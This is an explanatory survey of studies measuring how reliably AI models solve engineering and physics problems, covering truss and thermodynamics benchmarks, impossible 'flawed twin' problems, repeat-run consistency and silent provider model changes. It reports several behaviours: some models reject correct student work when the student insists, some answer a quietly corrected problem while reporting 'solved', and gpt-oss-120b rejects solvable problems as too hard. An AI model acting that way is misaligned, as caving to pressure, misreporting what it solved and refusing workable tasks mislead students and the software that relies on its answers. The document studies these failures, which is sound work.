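The models had trouble with supercritical water, which exists above about 374 °C and 22 MPa, where liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. Near the critical point, small changes in temperature or pressure sharply change its properties. For water at 402 °C and 25.3 MPa, one model gave an enthalpy of 1,887 kJ/kg, apparently by interpolating between memorised table entries. The correct value is 2,585.8 kJ/kg, so the answer was 27% too low. On the ten supercritical questions, the models scored from 45% to 89.5%.

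The compressor problems often went wrong because the models confused two formulas. Isentropic efficiency compares a real machine with an ideal one that has no losses. A real turbine delivers less work than the ideal, so the ideal work is multiplied by the efficiency. A real compressor needs more work than the ideal, so the ideal work is divided by it. If the ideal work is 200 kJ/kg and the efficiency is 80%, the compressor needs

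$$w = \frac{200}{0.80} = 250 \text{ kJ/kg}$$

A model that multiplies by the efficiency, as for a turbine, gets 160 kJ/kg. This is 36% too low and physically impossible, because the real machine would need less work than an ideal one. A student who noticed this could reject the answer without remembering the formula. A calculator would not catch the error, and asking the model again may not help, since Düzkar found that mistakes of this kind persisted across runs.

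In a preliminary trial, Düzkar let the models look up properties in CoolProp. Their scores on property lookups rose to nearly 100% once they no longer relied on memory, but their scores on full cycles barely changed because they still made errors in method.

### Scores in late 2026

The best models now make few mistakes on simple trusses. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 truss problems, each with a drawing. A problem counted as solved only if every requested force was within 1% and every tension or compression label was right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0%, and five other models solved more than 90%. The paper cites an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4 got 14% of the statics questions in an FE civil engineering set right.

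These results come from different questions, so they cannot give an exact rate of improvement, but they clearly show that models have improved. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), which tested models that anyone can download, also found that performance in mechanics kept rising with release date.

A recent release date does not guarantee a good score, however. The models in TrussTutor-Bench released in July 2026 scored between 64.5% and 95.5%, so a student who says "I checked it with AI" may have used a model from either end of that range.

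Solving a problem is also different from judging someone else's solution. Apostolakis and colleagues showed each model a correct solution and a message from a student who insisted it was wrong and said that friends, the professor and the textbook all contradicted it. The table shows how often some of the models solved the problems and how often they confirmed that the student's work was correct.

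| Model | Solved the problem | Confirmed correct work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

GLM-5.3-Flash rejected the correct solution to half of the problems it had solved itself, while Gemini 4 Argon did so for 1.6% of the problems it had solved. The researchers did not test how the models judged correct work when asked neutrally, so the student's insistence may not have caused all of these rejections.

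The models were much better at finding real errors. When the researchers planted one mistake in a solution and asked whether the solution was correct, every model identified the step with the mistake at least 90% of the time. However, nearly all the planted mistakes were in the first or second step, and the solutions were neatly typed and numbered, unlike most homework.

### What affects a score

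A model may have seen a published question or its solution during training. Apostolakis and colleagues did not test for this directly, but they took 98 of their problems from textbooks and wrote the other 102 themselves, which allows a rough comparison. Ten of the 13 models did better on the textbook problems. The largest gap was 9 percentage points, for GLM-5.3-Flash, but the median was only 1.8, which suggests that having seen the problems before explains little of the best models' success on trusses. The team has kept most of the problems private to keep them useful for testing. ThermoQA is public, so future models may train on it, but its program can generate new problems with different numbers.

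Changing the numbers in a known question is another way to look for memorized answers. *EngiBench* (2025), a set of engineering problems at three levels of difficulty, includes altered versions for this purpose, and Düzkar notes that models were sensitive to changed numbers. In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, Culleton and Chang (2026) had ChatGPT generate 25 statics questions, redrew them as diagrams, and then changed the values in the diagrams. ChatGPT-5 solved all 25 as text, 17 as diagrams and 15 with new values. Changing the values lowered the total by only two questions, and the score on multi-step problems rose from four of ten to six. A test this small can't distinguish memorization from chance.

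The drop from 25 to 17 is more informative because only the form of the questions changed. But the researchers had deliberately looked for questions that ChatGPT could answer as text, so a perfect starting score was to be expected.

Images were also a major source of error in a much larger exam study. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the models answered in October 2025. GPT-5 scored highest overall, at 79.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest, at 71.3%. All four models scored 82% to 84% on questions without a figure, but on questions with one, GPT-5 fell to 73.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 53.5%.

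Questions with figures may also be harder in other ways. For example, every electronics question in the exams had a figure, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the image from that of the subject. Every problem in TrussTutor-Bench came with a drawing, and GPT-6 Astra still solved 97% of them. Simple line drawings are no longer much of an obstacle for the best models of late 2026, but a photograph of a crowded circuit diagram could well be.

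Scores that include partial credit overstate how often the final answers are right. The three o1-preview runs at Kaiserslautern together earned 59% of the available points, but only one of the three solutions was fully correct. Claude Opus 4.6's 94.1% on ThermoQA is likewise a share of the available credit, most of it for individual steps, and the share of problems it solved without any error could be much lower. ThermoQA's scoring was also slightly generous, because it used two methods to extract each value from the model's text and counted a step as correct if either found the right value. All-or-nothing scores, such as those of TrussTutor-Bench, are more useful to someone who only wants the final number.

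Most of these studies cover a single subject, and a model can do well in one and badly in another, so results from one subject don't establish its error rate across engineering. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems built from templates, now includes results for 2026 models. On its geotechnical problems, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the correct final answer 98.7% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 99.3%. On truss problems, they scored 71.5% and 74.0%. The drawings, the stricter marking and the subject itself may all have contributed to the gap.

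Exam questions are also more carefully worded than what students type. Geißler and colleagues rewrote their text questions for GPT-4o without changing the physics. Its accuracy fell from 52% to 40% when the wording was less clear. A few spelling mistakes made no difference, but many lowered it to 41%.

A single run doesn't show how much a model's answers can vary. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad asked every question once in Persian and once in English. Each model's total was nearly the same in both languages, but between 13.6% and 19.6% of its answers were right in only one language, and these differences largely cancelled out. Because the researchers ran each language only once, their results can't separate the differences caused by translation from those that would have occurred if they had asked twice in Persian.

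The largest gap is between exams and engineering practice. An exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it and has one correct answer, whereas an engineer often has to decide what to calculate and find the data first. The Stanford problems with missing data were closer to practice, and GPT-4 solved only two of 24. Düzkar reports that models in *EngiBench* also did much worse on open-ended tasks. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Cognitive Performance in Chemical Engineering Education* (2026) found that accuracy on its 110 problems fell steadily from 95% for recalling facts to 41% for creative design tasks. The paper appeared in February 2026 but tested ChatGPT 3.5, a much older model. Current models would surely score higher on the same problems, but the high scores of late 2026 come almost entirely from questions with a single right answer.

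Hope and colleagues add that practising engineers rarely depend on one unaided calculation. They have their work reviewed by peers, test it with simulations and prototypes, and use safety factors to allow for error. A student who copies a beam reaction from a chatbot just before a deadline has none of these safeguards.

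## Problems that have no solution

Exam questions nearly always have an answer, but homework sheets and design briefs sometimes contain a wrong value that makes the problem impossible. The useful reply is then to point out the mistake. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested how often 14 models pointed out such mistakes.

### A solvable problem and its flawed twin

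They built 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a solvable version and a flawed twin, which changes one value or assumption so that the situation it describes cannot exist. The pairs come from five families of six, each with its own kind of flaw:

- A two-span beam carries more than the load at which it collapses.
- A gauge reading contradicts the way a beam must move on its bed.
- A curved strip supposedly works as a switch by snapping through to the other side, but it is too shallow to snap.
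- A turbine disk spins faster than the speed at which it bursts.
- A disk shrunk onto a shaft supposedly stays tight after a spin test that would have loosened it.

A mistake in the answer key could make a sound problem look impossible, so the researchers solved every problem with two independent numerical methods and required the results to agree to one part in a million. For the two beam families and the strip, they also ran OpenSees, an established program for structural analysis, which confirmed every flaw. They did not run a third check on the two disk families. The two numerical methods use the same theory, so their agreement rules out calculation errors but not a poor choice of theory.

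The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed. Every reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if it gave "cannot solve" or left out a required answer.

A model that rejects every problem would do well on a test with only flawed problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 flawed versions, but it also rejected 14 of the solvable ones. Each time it objected only that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The solvable versions also show whether a model can do the mechanics. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25 of them but rejected only five of the matching flawed versions, so a lack of ability explains few of its failures.

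### One beam, four replies

In one pair of problems, a 7.8 m beam lies on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. A load of 130 kN acts 3.7 m from the left end, and a load of 510 kN acts 6.2 m from the same end. The heavier load presses the right side into the bed, and the left end lifts by 3.49 mm. A rough check also predicts lifting, because the combined load acts 5.69 m from the left end, outside the middle third of the beam, which is enough to tip up a stiff beam. The solvable version gives a gauge reading of 3.49 mm upwards at the left end. The flawed version changes only that reading, to 2.84 mm downwards.

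Four models replied to the flawed twin in four different ways:

- GPT-6 Astra reported "cannot solve" and explained that the data gave an uplift of about 3.49 mm, which contradicted the gauge.
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, gave the correct solution for a beam that lifts, and reported "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the left end had stayed on the bed, gave numbers for a beam in full contact, and reported "solved".
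- Claude Haiku 4.5 used 2.84 mm as the movement of the left end, built its answer on it, and reported "solved".

Sonnet 5's reply could easily mislead a student because it looks like a careful check. It even mentioned that a lifted end would show zero or upward movement. But it relied on the gauge to determine whether the beam had lifted, without checking the gauge reading against the loads.

The solvable versions in this family are a weaker control than those in the other families, because in five of the six the gauge reading gives one of the required answers. Haiku 4.5 got the uplift right in five of the six solvable versions but in none of five separate problems of the same type, so it presumably copied the reading.

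### How many flawed twins the models rejected

Thirteen of the models also attempted 52 standard problems on single topics. Eleven of them solved between 45 and 52, so these problems hardly separated them. Haiku 4.5 solved 13 and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. The 30 pairs separated the models far more clearly:

| Model | Solvable versions solved | Flawed twins rejected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
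| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
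| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

How well a model solves problems only roughly predicts whether it will reject an impossible one. GPT-5.5 solved seven fewer solvable versions than Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many of their flawed counterparts. Excluding gpt-oss-120b, 275 of the 279 rejections named the actual flaw, so few were lucky guesses.

The ranking may not hold for other problems. Yang and Wang chose most of the families because Sonnet 5 had failed trial problems from them, which puts that model at a disadvantage. All the problems were text without drawings, and the models had no calculator or other tools.

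The seven strongest models, which had each solved at least 22 of 25 additional hard problems, did worse on 20 simpler pairs drawn from the standard topics. Together they rejected 94% of the flawed twins in the 30 hard pairs but only 69% in the simpler pairs. In 25 of their 43 misses on the simpler pairs, the reply neither mentioned the flaw nor checked for it. No model rejected all 20 of the simpler flawed twins without a warning. Simplicity may not be the cause, because the simpler pairs had different kinds of flaw, including missing data and structures that could not carry any load. These flaws are probably closer to a typical homework error than a bursting turbine disk is.

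### Flaws that models noticed but reported as solved

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed twins. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they then answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". In eight of these, the model ignored the gauge, as Fable 5.1 did in the example. In two, it replaced the overloaded beam's load with the largest the beam could carry, and in one, it treated the supposedly tight disk as loose. In the twelfth reply, Opus 5 used the impossible load and calculated a bending moment that fits no possible state of the beam.

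Older and smaller models failed in other ways. In 14 of the 30 flawed twins, Sonnet 5 made a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, and in 5 of those it gave numbers for the impossible situation anyway. Haiku 4.5 neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it in 21 twins.

These descriptions come from two AI models, GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, which read the replies without knowing which model had produced them. A third model settled their disagreements. All three were also among the models under test, and no human expert checked their labels. The finding about the 11 corrected answers is better supported, because the researchers also compared the numbers with the keys. But eight of the 12 misses come from the gauge family, where ignoring one reading is an obvious way to get an answer. Such repairs may be less common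 with other flaws.

### Whether a repaired answer is an error

Fable 5.1's answer is arguably more useful than a bare "cannot solve" to an engineer who reads the whole reply, because it identifies the contradiction and gives the correct result for the loads and bed described. *FlowEdit* (2026) defends this kind of reply in mathematics, arguing that a problem with conflicting conditions usually has several solutions, one for each consistent set of conditions, and that a model should list them.

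However, Fable 5.1 gave only one of the possible repairs. Its answer is right if the gauge is faulty. If the gauge is sound, then a load, the stiffness of the bed or the assumption that the bed cannot pull must be wrong, and the answer may be wrong too. The problem does not contain enough information to determine which condition is at fault. A good repair therefore has to make clear which condition was dropped and that the result depends on that choice.

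Researchers differ in how they score such replies. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) credits a model if its output clearly explains at least one real flaw. By that rule, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 would each have scored about 30 out of 30. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked models to prove false theorems. They did not count it as a failure when a model proved the true version without saying so, but they considered it better to correct the user openly.

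A repaired answer marked "solved" is an error for software that reads only the status. The program receives numbers for a different problem from the one set, with no sign that anything is wrong. Reading the short "reason" field as well would not always help, because in five of the 11 repairs the correction appeared only in the model's working. A student who skips to the final number can miss the correction in much the same way.

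The answer form was partly to blame. It had no accurate status for a model that had solved a corrected version of the problem, and it required a reason only when the model chose "cannot solve".

### A result that did not repeat

Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed versions of the problems in its first three runs. About a day later, with the same prompts and model name, it rejected 12. It still solved 28 of the solvable versions, compared with 29 in the first run. The results for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed over the same period.

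Yang and Wang suggest that Anthropic may have changed the model it serves as Opus 5, or that Opus 5 may vary more between runs than the first three runs showed. Their counts favour a change in the service over chance alone, but do not prove it. The first three totals differed only because of nine pairs, on which Opus 5 rejected 3, 6 and then 9 flawed twins. On the other 21 pairs, it rejected 20 flawed twins in each of those runs, but at most 12 in the later run.

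A single run can be a poor basis for comparing models. In the first results, Opus 5 appeared far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at rejecting impossible problems, by 23 to 7. In the later runs, its lead narrowed to 12 to 9.

### Offering the status "flawed"

In the later runs, the researchers also tested four Anthropic models with a different answer form, which replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The rest of the prompt stayed the same and contained no instruction to check the problem. The table shows the results for the original form, then the new one.

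| Model | Flawed twins rejected | Solvable versions solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejection rose significantly in three of the four models. Sonnet 5.5 had little room to improve. Part of Sonnet 5's gain may be an artefact, because six of its 16 attempts at flawed twins with the original form produced no reply and were counted as failures.

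With the new form, Opus 4.8 rejected every flawed twin, although it had not mentioned the flaw in most of its misses in the first collection. The form therefore did more than relabel flaws that the models had already noticed. Asking for a type of defect may have prompted Opus 4.8 to look for one. The original results are also consistent with the idea that models answer because training and tests reward answering over abstaining, but the experiment did not test this.

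Three models solved fewer of the solvable versions with the new form. False alarms account for only part of the decline, because Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each raised two and Sonnet 5.5 raised none. The researchers ran each form only once in this comparison, so some of the decline could be due to chance.

A warning also had mixed effects. On nine of the hard pairs, the researchers told all 14 models to check for flaws and offered them the status "flawed". Every model that had missed a flaw rejected more flawed twins, but five models raised more false alarms. GPT-5.5 got both versions right in only four pairs, down from seven. On the 20 simpler pairs, the warning gave most models a better trade-off. Opus 5 rejected 17 flawed twins instead of 8, and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 20 instead of 16 but raised one false alarm.

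### Other tests of flawed premises

Petrov and colleagues also built their theorem test from solvable problems, using 504 from 2025 mathematics competitions. A model turned each problem into a plausible false statement, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the results. One original problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asked for a proof of the false claim that the difference was 40.

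The best of ten models, GPT-5, accepted and "proved" 29% of the false statements, and the worst accepted about 70%. On the problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements when it could prove the original theorem and 47.7% when it could not. Models are therefore more easily misled by problems that are too hard for them, but they are sometimes misled even by problems they can solve. These are 2025 models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

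The models accepted fewer false statements when the researchers told them to check each statement first. Most of the gain came from replies in which the model proved a corrected version of the statement without mentioning the change, much like the engineering repairs.

A model that rejects one kind of flawed question may miss another. BullshitBench, published by the model-comparison site Arena, has 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense. One example in The Decoder (2026) asks how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed twins in mechanics but, according to The Decoder, clearly objected to only about 45% of the BullshitBench questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Arena's ranking with 91%, yet the later Sonnet 5 rejected only three of the flawed twins. A reader can spot the problem with the tabs question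 without any calculation, but has to work through the mechanics to find the false gauge reading.

Tests on mathematics problems support the finding that models' responses depend on which answers they are permitted to give. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave six open models 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants. When told that they could call a problem unsolvable, all six did so much more often, but some also rejected more solvable problems, especially in French and Greek.

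*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), by the same group, examined the internal activity of seven open models. The group trained one simple classifier to predict from this activity whether a problem was solvable, and another to predict whether the model would call it solvable. Hints that a problem might be unsolvable mostly changed the second prediction. In Gemma 4 31B, for example, a mild hint changed only the second prediction in 34.6% of cases and only the first in 6.6%. This fits the idea that a model can register a flaw without reporting it, but the evidence is indirect because the first classifier was trained on the correct labels and was often wrong. The results show that the activity contains some information about solvability, but not that the model uses it.

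Models may notice a missing value more readily than a wrong one. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported claims to school-level word problems and tested four small open models. One problem asked for a total in dollars but gave no prices. When the added claim was that Jones was born in Ohio, one model replied that it could not determine the total. When the claim was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. The four models pointed out the missing information 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the added claim included a number they could use.

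Madiraju acknowledges that accepting the price is reasonable, since the person asking supplied it and nothing contradicts it. The false gauge reading does contradict the rest of the problem, but it fits easily into a calculation, and Haiku 4.5 used it without question. A mistyped load in a homework problem would look just as usable.

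## The same question asked many times

Most of the scores so far come from asking each question once or a few times. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each question 100 times. They used the 20 mechanics questions from the Force Concept Inventory and 26 questions from the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism, a similar multiple-choice test. The model chose the right letter in 76.25% of the 2,000 mechanics runs and 57.12% of the 2,600 electricity runs.

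### Always right, always wrong or split

GPT-5.1 got 14 of the 20 mechanics questions right in nearly every run and three wrong in every run. On the other three, it was sometimes right, in 131 of 300 runs overall. So at most three questions had a success rate near the 76% average. The three questions it always got wrong accounted for 300 of its 475 wrong answers.

In electricity, GPT-5.1 was again right every time on eleven questions. It was never right on two, and on one of those it chose the same wrong letter in 87 of 100 runs. On the remaining 13 questions, it averaged about 30% correct. On some of these, it found the right letter in 2 to 10 runs and mostly chose one particular wrong option. On several others, it was right in 30% to 50% of runs and spread its answers over two or more letters.

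Asking again would reveal the questions on which the model's answers are evenly split, but on others it could lower a student's chance of getting the right answer. Suppose a model gets a question right in 10% of runs. A student who asks three times and trusts any letter that comes up at least twice will get the right answer only 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% from asking once.

The percentages apply to a narrow set-up. Because the questions were screenshots, some stable errors may come from misreading a figure the same way each time rather than from wrong physics. GPT-5.1 could output only a single letter, with no written solution. A temperature below 1.0 would probably have made the answers to some of the split questions look consistent. The Force Concept Inventory dates from 1992, and its questions may well have been in the model's training data. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and newer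 models would probably score higher.

### Measuring agreement

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues at IBM (2026) repeated questions less often but compared many more models. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, they asked open models general-knowledge and medical questions ten times each. Small models, with 2 to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), typically answered 50% to 85% of the questions consistently. Medium-sized models did so far more often.

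The preprint of that study, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, counts a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers are the same letter. The table shows some of its results on the general-knowledge questions. All percentages except accuracy are rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Temperature | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Inconsistent | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
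| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 21% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 50% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 13% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 6% | 80.5% |

Raising the temperature more than doubled the share of questions that the small Llama model answered inconsistently, but lowered its accuracy by only three percentage points. It also made most of that model's consistent errors inconsistent. The larger Llama model's errors changed little. Even at temperature 1.0, it was consistent on 94% of the questions and consistently wrong on 16%. Repeating a question is therefore least useful for finding errors in the kind of model that looks most dependable, at least among these older models. The results were less clear for the medical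 questions, where consistent answers were usually no more accurate at higher temperatures.

*LLM Stability* (Atil, Chittams and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group that studied "deterministic" settings, proposed two total agreement rates for longer responses. TARa@N is the share of questions on which a model gives the same final answer in all N runs, right or wrong. TARr@N is the share on which the raw text is identical in all N runs. One different answer breaks total agreement, so the rates can only stay level or fall as runs are added.

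One study ran models of its time five times on eight tasks at temperature zero. When GPT-4o's prompts included worked examples, its median agreement rate across the tasks was 94% for final answers and 3% for raw text. On college mathematics, it scored between 70% and 77% but gave the same answer in all five runs on only 63% of the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer every time on 99% of those questions but scored only 32% or 33%, so choosing a tutor by agreement alone would have favored the less accurate model.

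Agreement also tended to be lower where a model's outputs were longer. Harder tasks may cause both the longer outputs and the lower agreement, but the link is still a reason to be cautious about the IBM figures. That study cut most responses off after three tokens, while a full page of working has many more places where repeated answers can diverge.

Newer models can also give consistent answers that are wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 had the highest self-agreement (0.89, where 1 means identical answers) but was no more accurate than a smaller model.

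### Right in every session

*Accuracy and response repeatability of three large language models* (Antony, Harikrishnan and Jayasheelan, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for dentistry questions. Three professors wrote 60 multiple-choice questions for an undergraduate course, and the researchers entered them into three free chat services in the morning, at noon and in the evening for three days.

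| Model | Right answers out of 540 | Questions right in all nine sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 534 (98.9%) | 55 of 60 (91.7%) |
| GPT-5.3 | 531 (98.3%) | 53 of 60 (88.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 528 (97.8%) | 55 of 60 (91.7%) |

None of the models gave the same wrong answer in all nine sessions, so asking again would eventually have exposed every error in this test. Gemini's six errors were spread over five questions, so nearly all were isolated. The pattern was quite different for the physics questions GPT-5.1 did worst on, and the difficulty of the questions may explain much of the contrast. All three models gave varying answers to one dentistry question, which led the researchers to suspect its wording.

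Results from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period were much worse. Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, asked four chatbots the same 30 questions from Japan's licensing exam for dietitians in ten sessions. Each chatbot got only 10% to 30% of the questions right all ten times, although two had scored above the 60% pass mark on the exam.

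A model's total score can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 scored between 201 and 208 in five attempts at a 335-question exam, but it changed its response to 21% to 33% of the questions from one attempt to the next. In *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test of reading engineering drawings, the overall scores of eleven models had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 3 percentage points across three runs, which likewise doesn't show that the models gave the same answers each time.

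Repeating questions can also reveal differences between models that score similarly on one run. Yang and Wang gave two current models 25 hard mechanics problems three times. The models' first-run scores were too close to separate them with confidence, but GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them all three times.

### How many runs it takes

If a model answers a question wrongly with probability $e$, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong answer in $n$ runs is $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 10%, the chance that three runs show no error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

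| True error rate | Looks perfect in 3 runs | Looks perfect in 10 runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 51.2% | 10.7% | 14 |
| 10% | 72.9% | 34.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 85.7% | 59.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 94.1% | 81.7% | 149 |
| 1% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 299 |

Three right answers in a row are weak evidence, because they rule out only error rates above about 63% with 95% confidence. Even the eleven mechanics questions that GPT-5.1 got right all 100 times could each have a true error rate of up to 3%. The IBM rule is even more lenient because it allows one different answer in ten. If a model gives a different answer from its usual one 10% of the time, the question would still pass as consistent about 74% of the time.

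None of this arithmetic helps with a stable error, which looks as reassuring after 300 runs as after three.

A few runs are more informative about a whole test than about a single question, because the evidence adds up across questions. If a model had a 10% error rate on each of 50 questions, three runs would produce at least one wrong answer on 13 or 14 of them, on average. That would be enough to show that the model is unstable, but not to identify every question on which it is unstable.

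Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked out what repetition adds to the precision of a total score. With $N$ questions and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the success rate differs between questions and $\mu_w$ measures how much the result on one question varies between runs. More runs shrink only the second term. The researchers gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each, mostly at temperature 0.3. On average, a model passed or failed a problem in all five runs about 80% of the time, so the second term was small to begin with. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%.

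Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend doing two or three pilot runs to measure how unstable the model is, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. That is good advice for estimating how a model does on programming problems in general. But a lecturer who wants to know whether the model will give students the right answer to question 4 on this week's homework has to repeat question 4, because only repeats can show how much the answer varies. The 14% also depends on the temperature and the mix of problems, and would be higher for a test with more questions of medium difficulty.

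### Repeating and rewording

Students rarely word the same question identically. A test of how rewording affects answers needs exact repeats as a baseline, because some answers would have changed anyway. *Robots in the City* (2026) has such a baseline, although it concerns preferences and not technical questions. Two open models chose between pairs of images, and they made the same choice again in 81% and 82% of exact repeats. When the images swapped sides, agreement fell to 74% and 75%, so most of the disagreement after a swap was the models' ordinary variation.

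The share of the variation in accuracy that comes from wording differs greatly between models. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave small models 2,365 multiple-choice questions in 32 formats, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The accuracy of one Qwen model varied by 8 percentage points across the formats, and wording accounted for 71% of the variance. The accuracy of another model of the same size varied by 26 points, mostly because of the number of examples, and wording accounted for only 19% of the variance.

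*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models with both repeats and rewordings of questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form families of four, each built from one original question. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout.

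The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeats and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the highest scorer on this measure. Much of the fall comes from requiring several correct answers together, since four independent answers with a 97% chance each would all be right only 88.5% of the time. The combined score also doesn't separate failures caused by repeats from those caused by rewording.

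These five models gave at least one right answer in every family. They evidently had the basic abilities but used them unreliably. Errors in reading images made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

The exam overstates how often current models answer ordinary simple questions incorrectly. The team at Google kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and the team also looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. But reading a diagram in a statics problem involves the same counting and label reading, and one misread label can lead to a wrong answer even when the rest of the solution is sound.

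### When the provider changes the model

Runs made weeks apart may not test the same system. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the company delivers the same model differently, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind a name. New safety filters or default settings would count as version drift.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes. The researchers sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities that the service reported for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly for numerical reasons even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages and looked for large jumps. When they deliberately altered five open models, the method could detect changes as small as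 a single step of further training.

They then checked 189 model services from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the companies, or just under one per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their files. But open-weight models also made up most of the services tracked. The researchers detected no changes in the 19 services run by OpenAI itself.

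When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. One of those two, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers therefore had no confirmation that any particular change was real. A shift in the probabilities after "x" also does not show whether a beam problem would now get a different answer. The method works only where a company reports token probabilities, and the ten companies did not include Anthropic or Google, so the results do not help explain the sudden drop in Opus 5's rejections of flawed problems.

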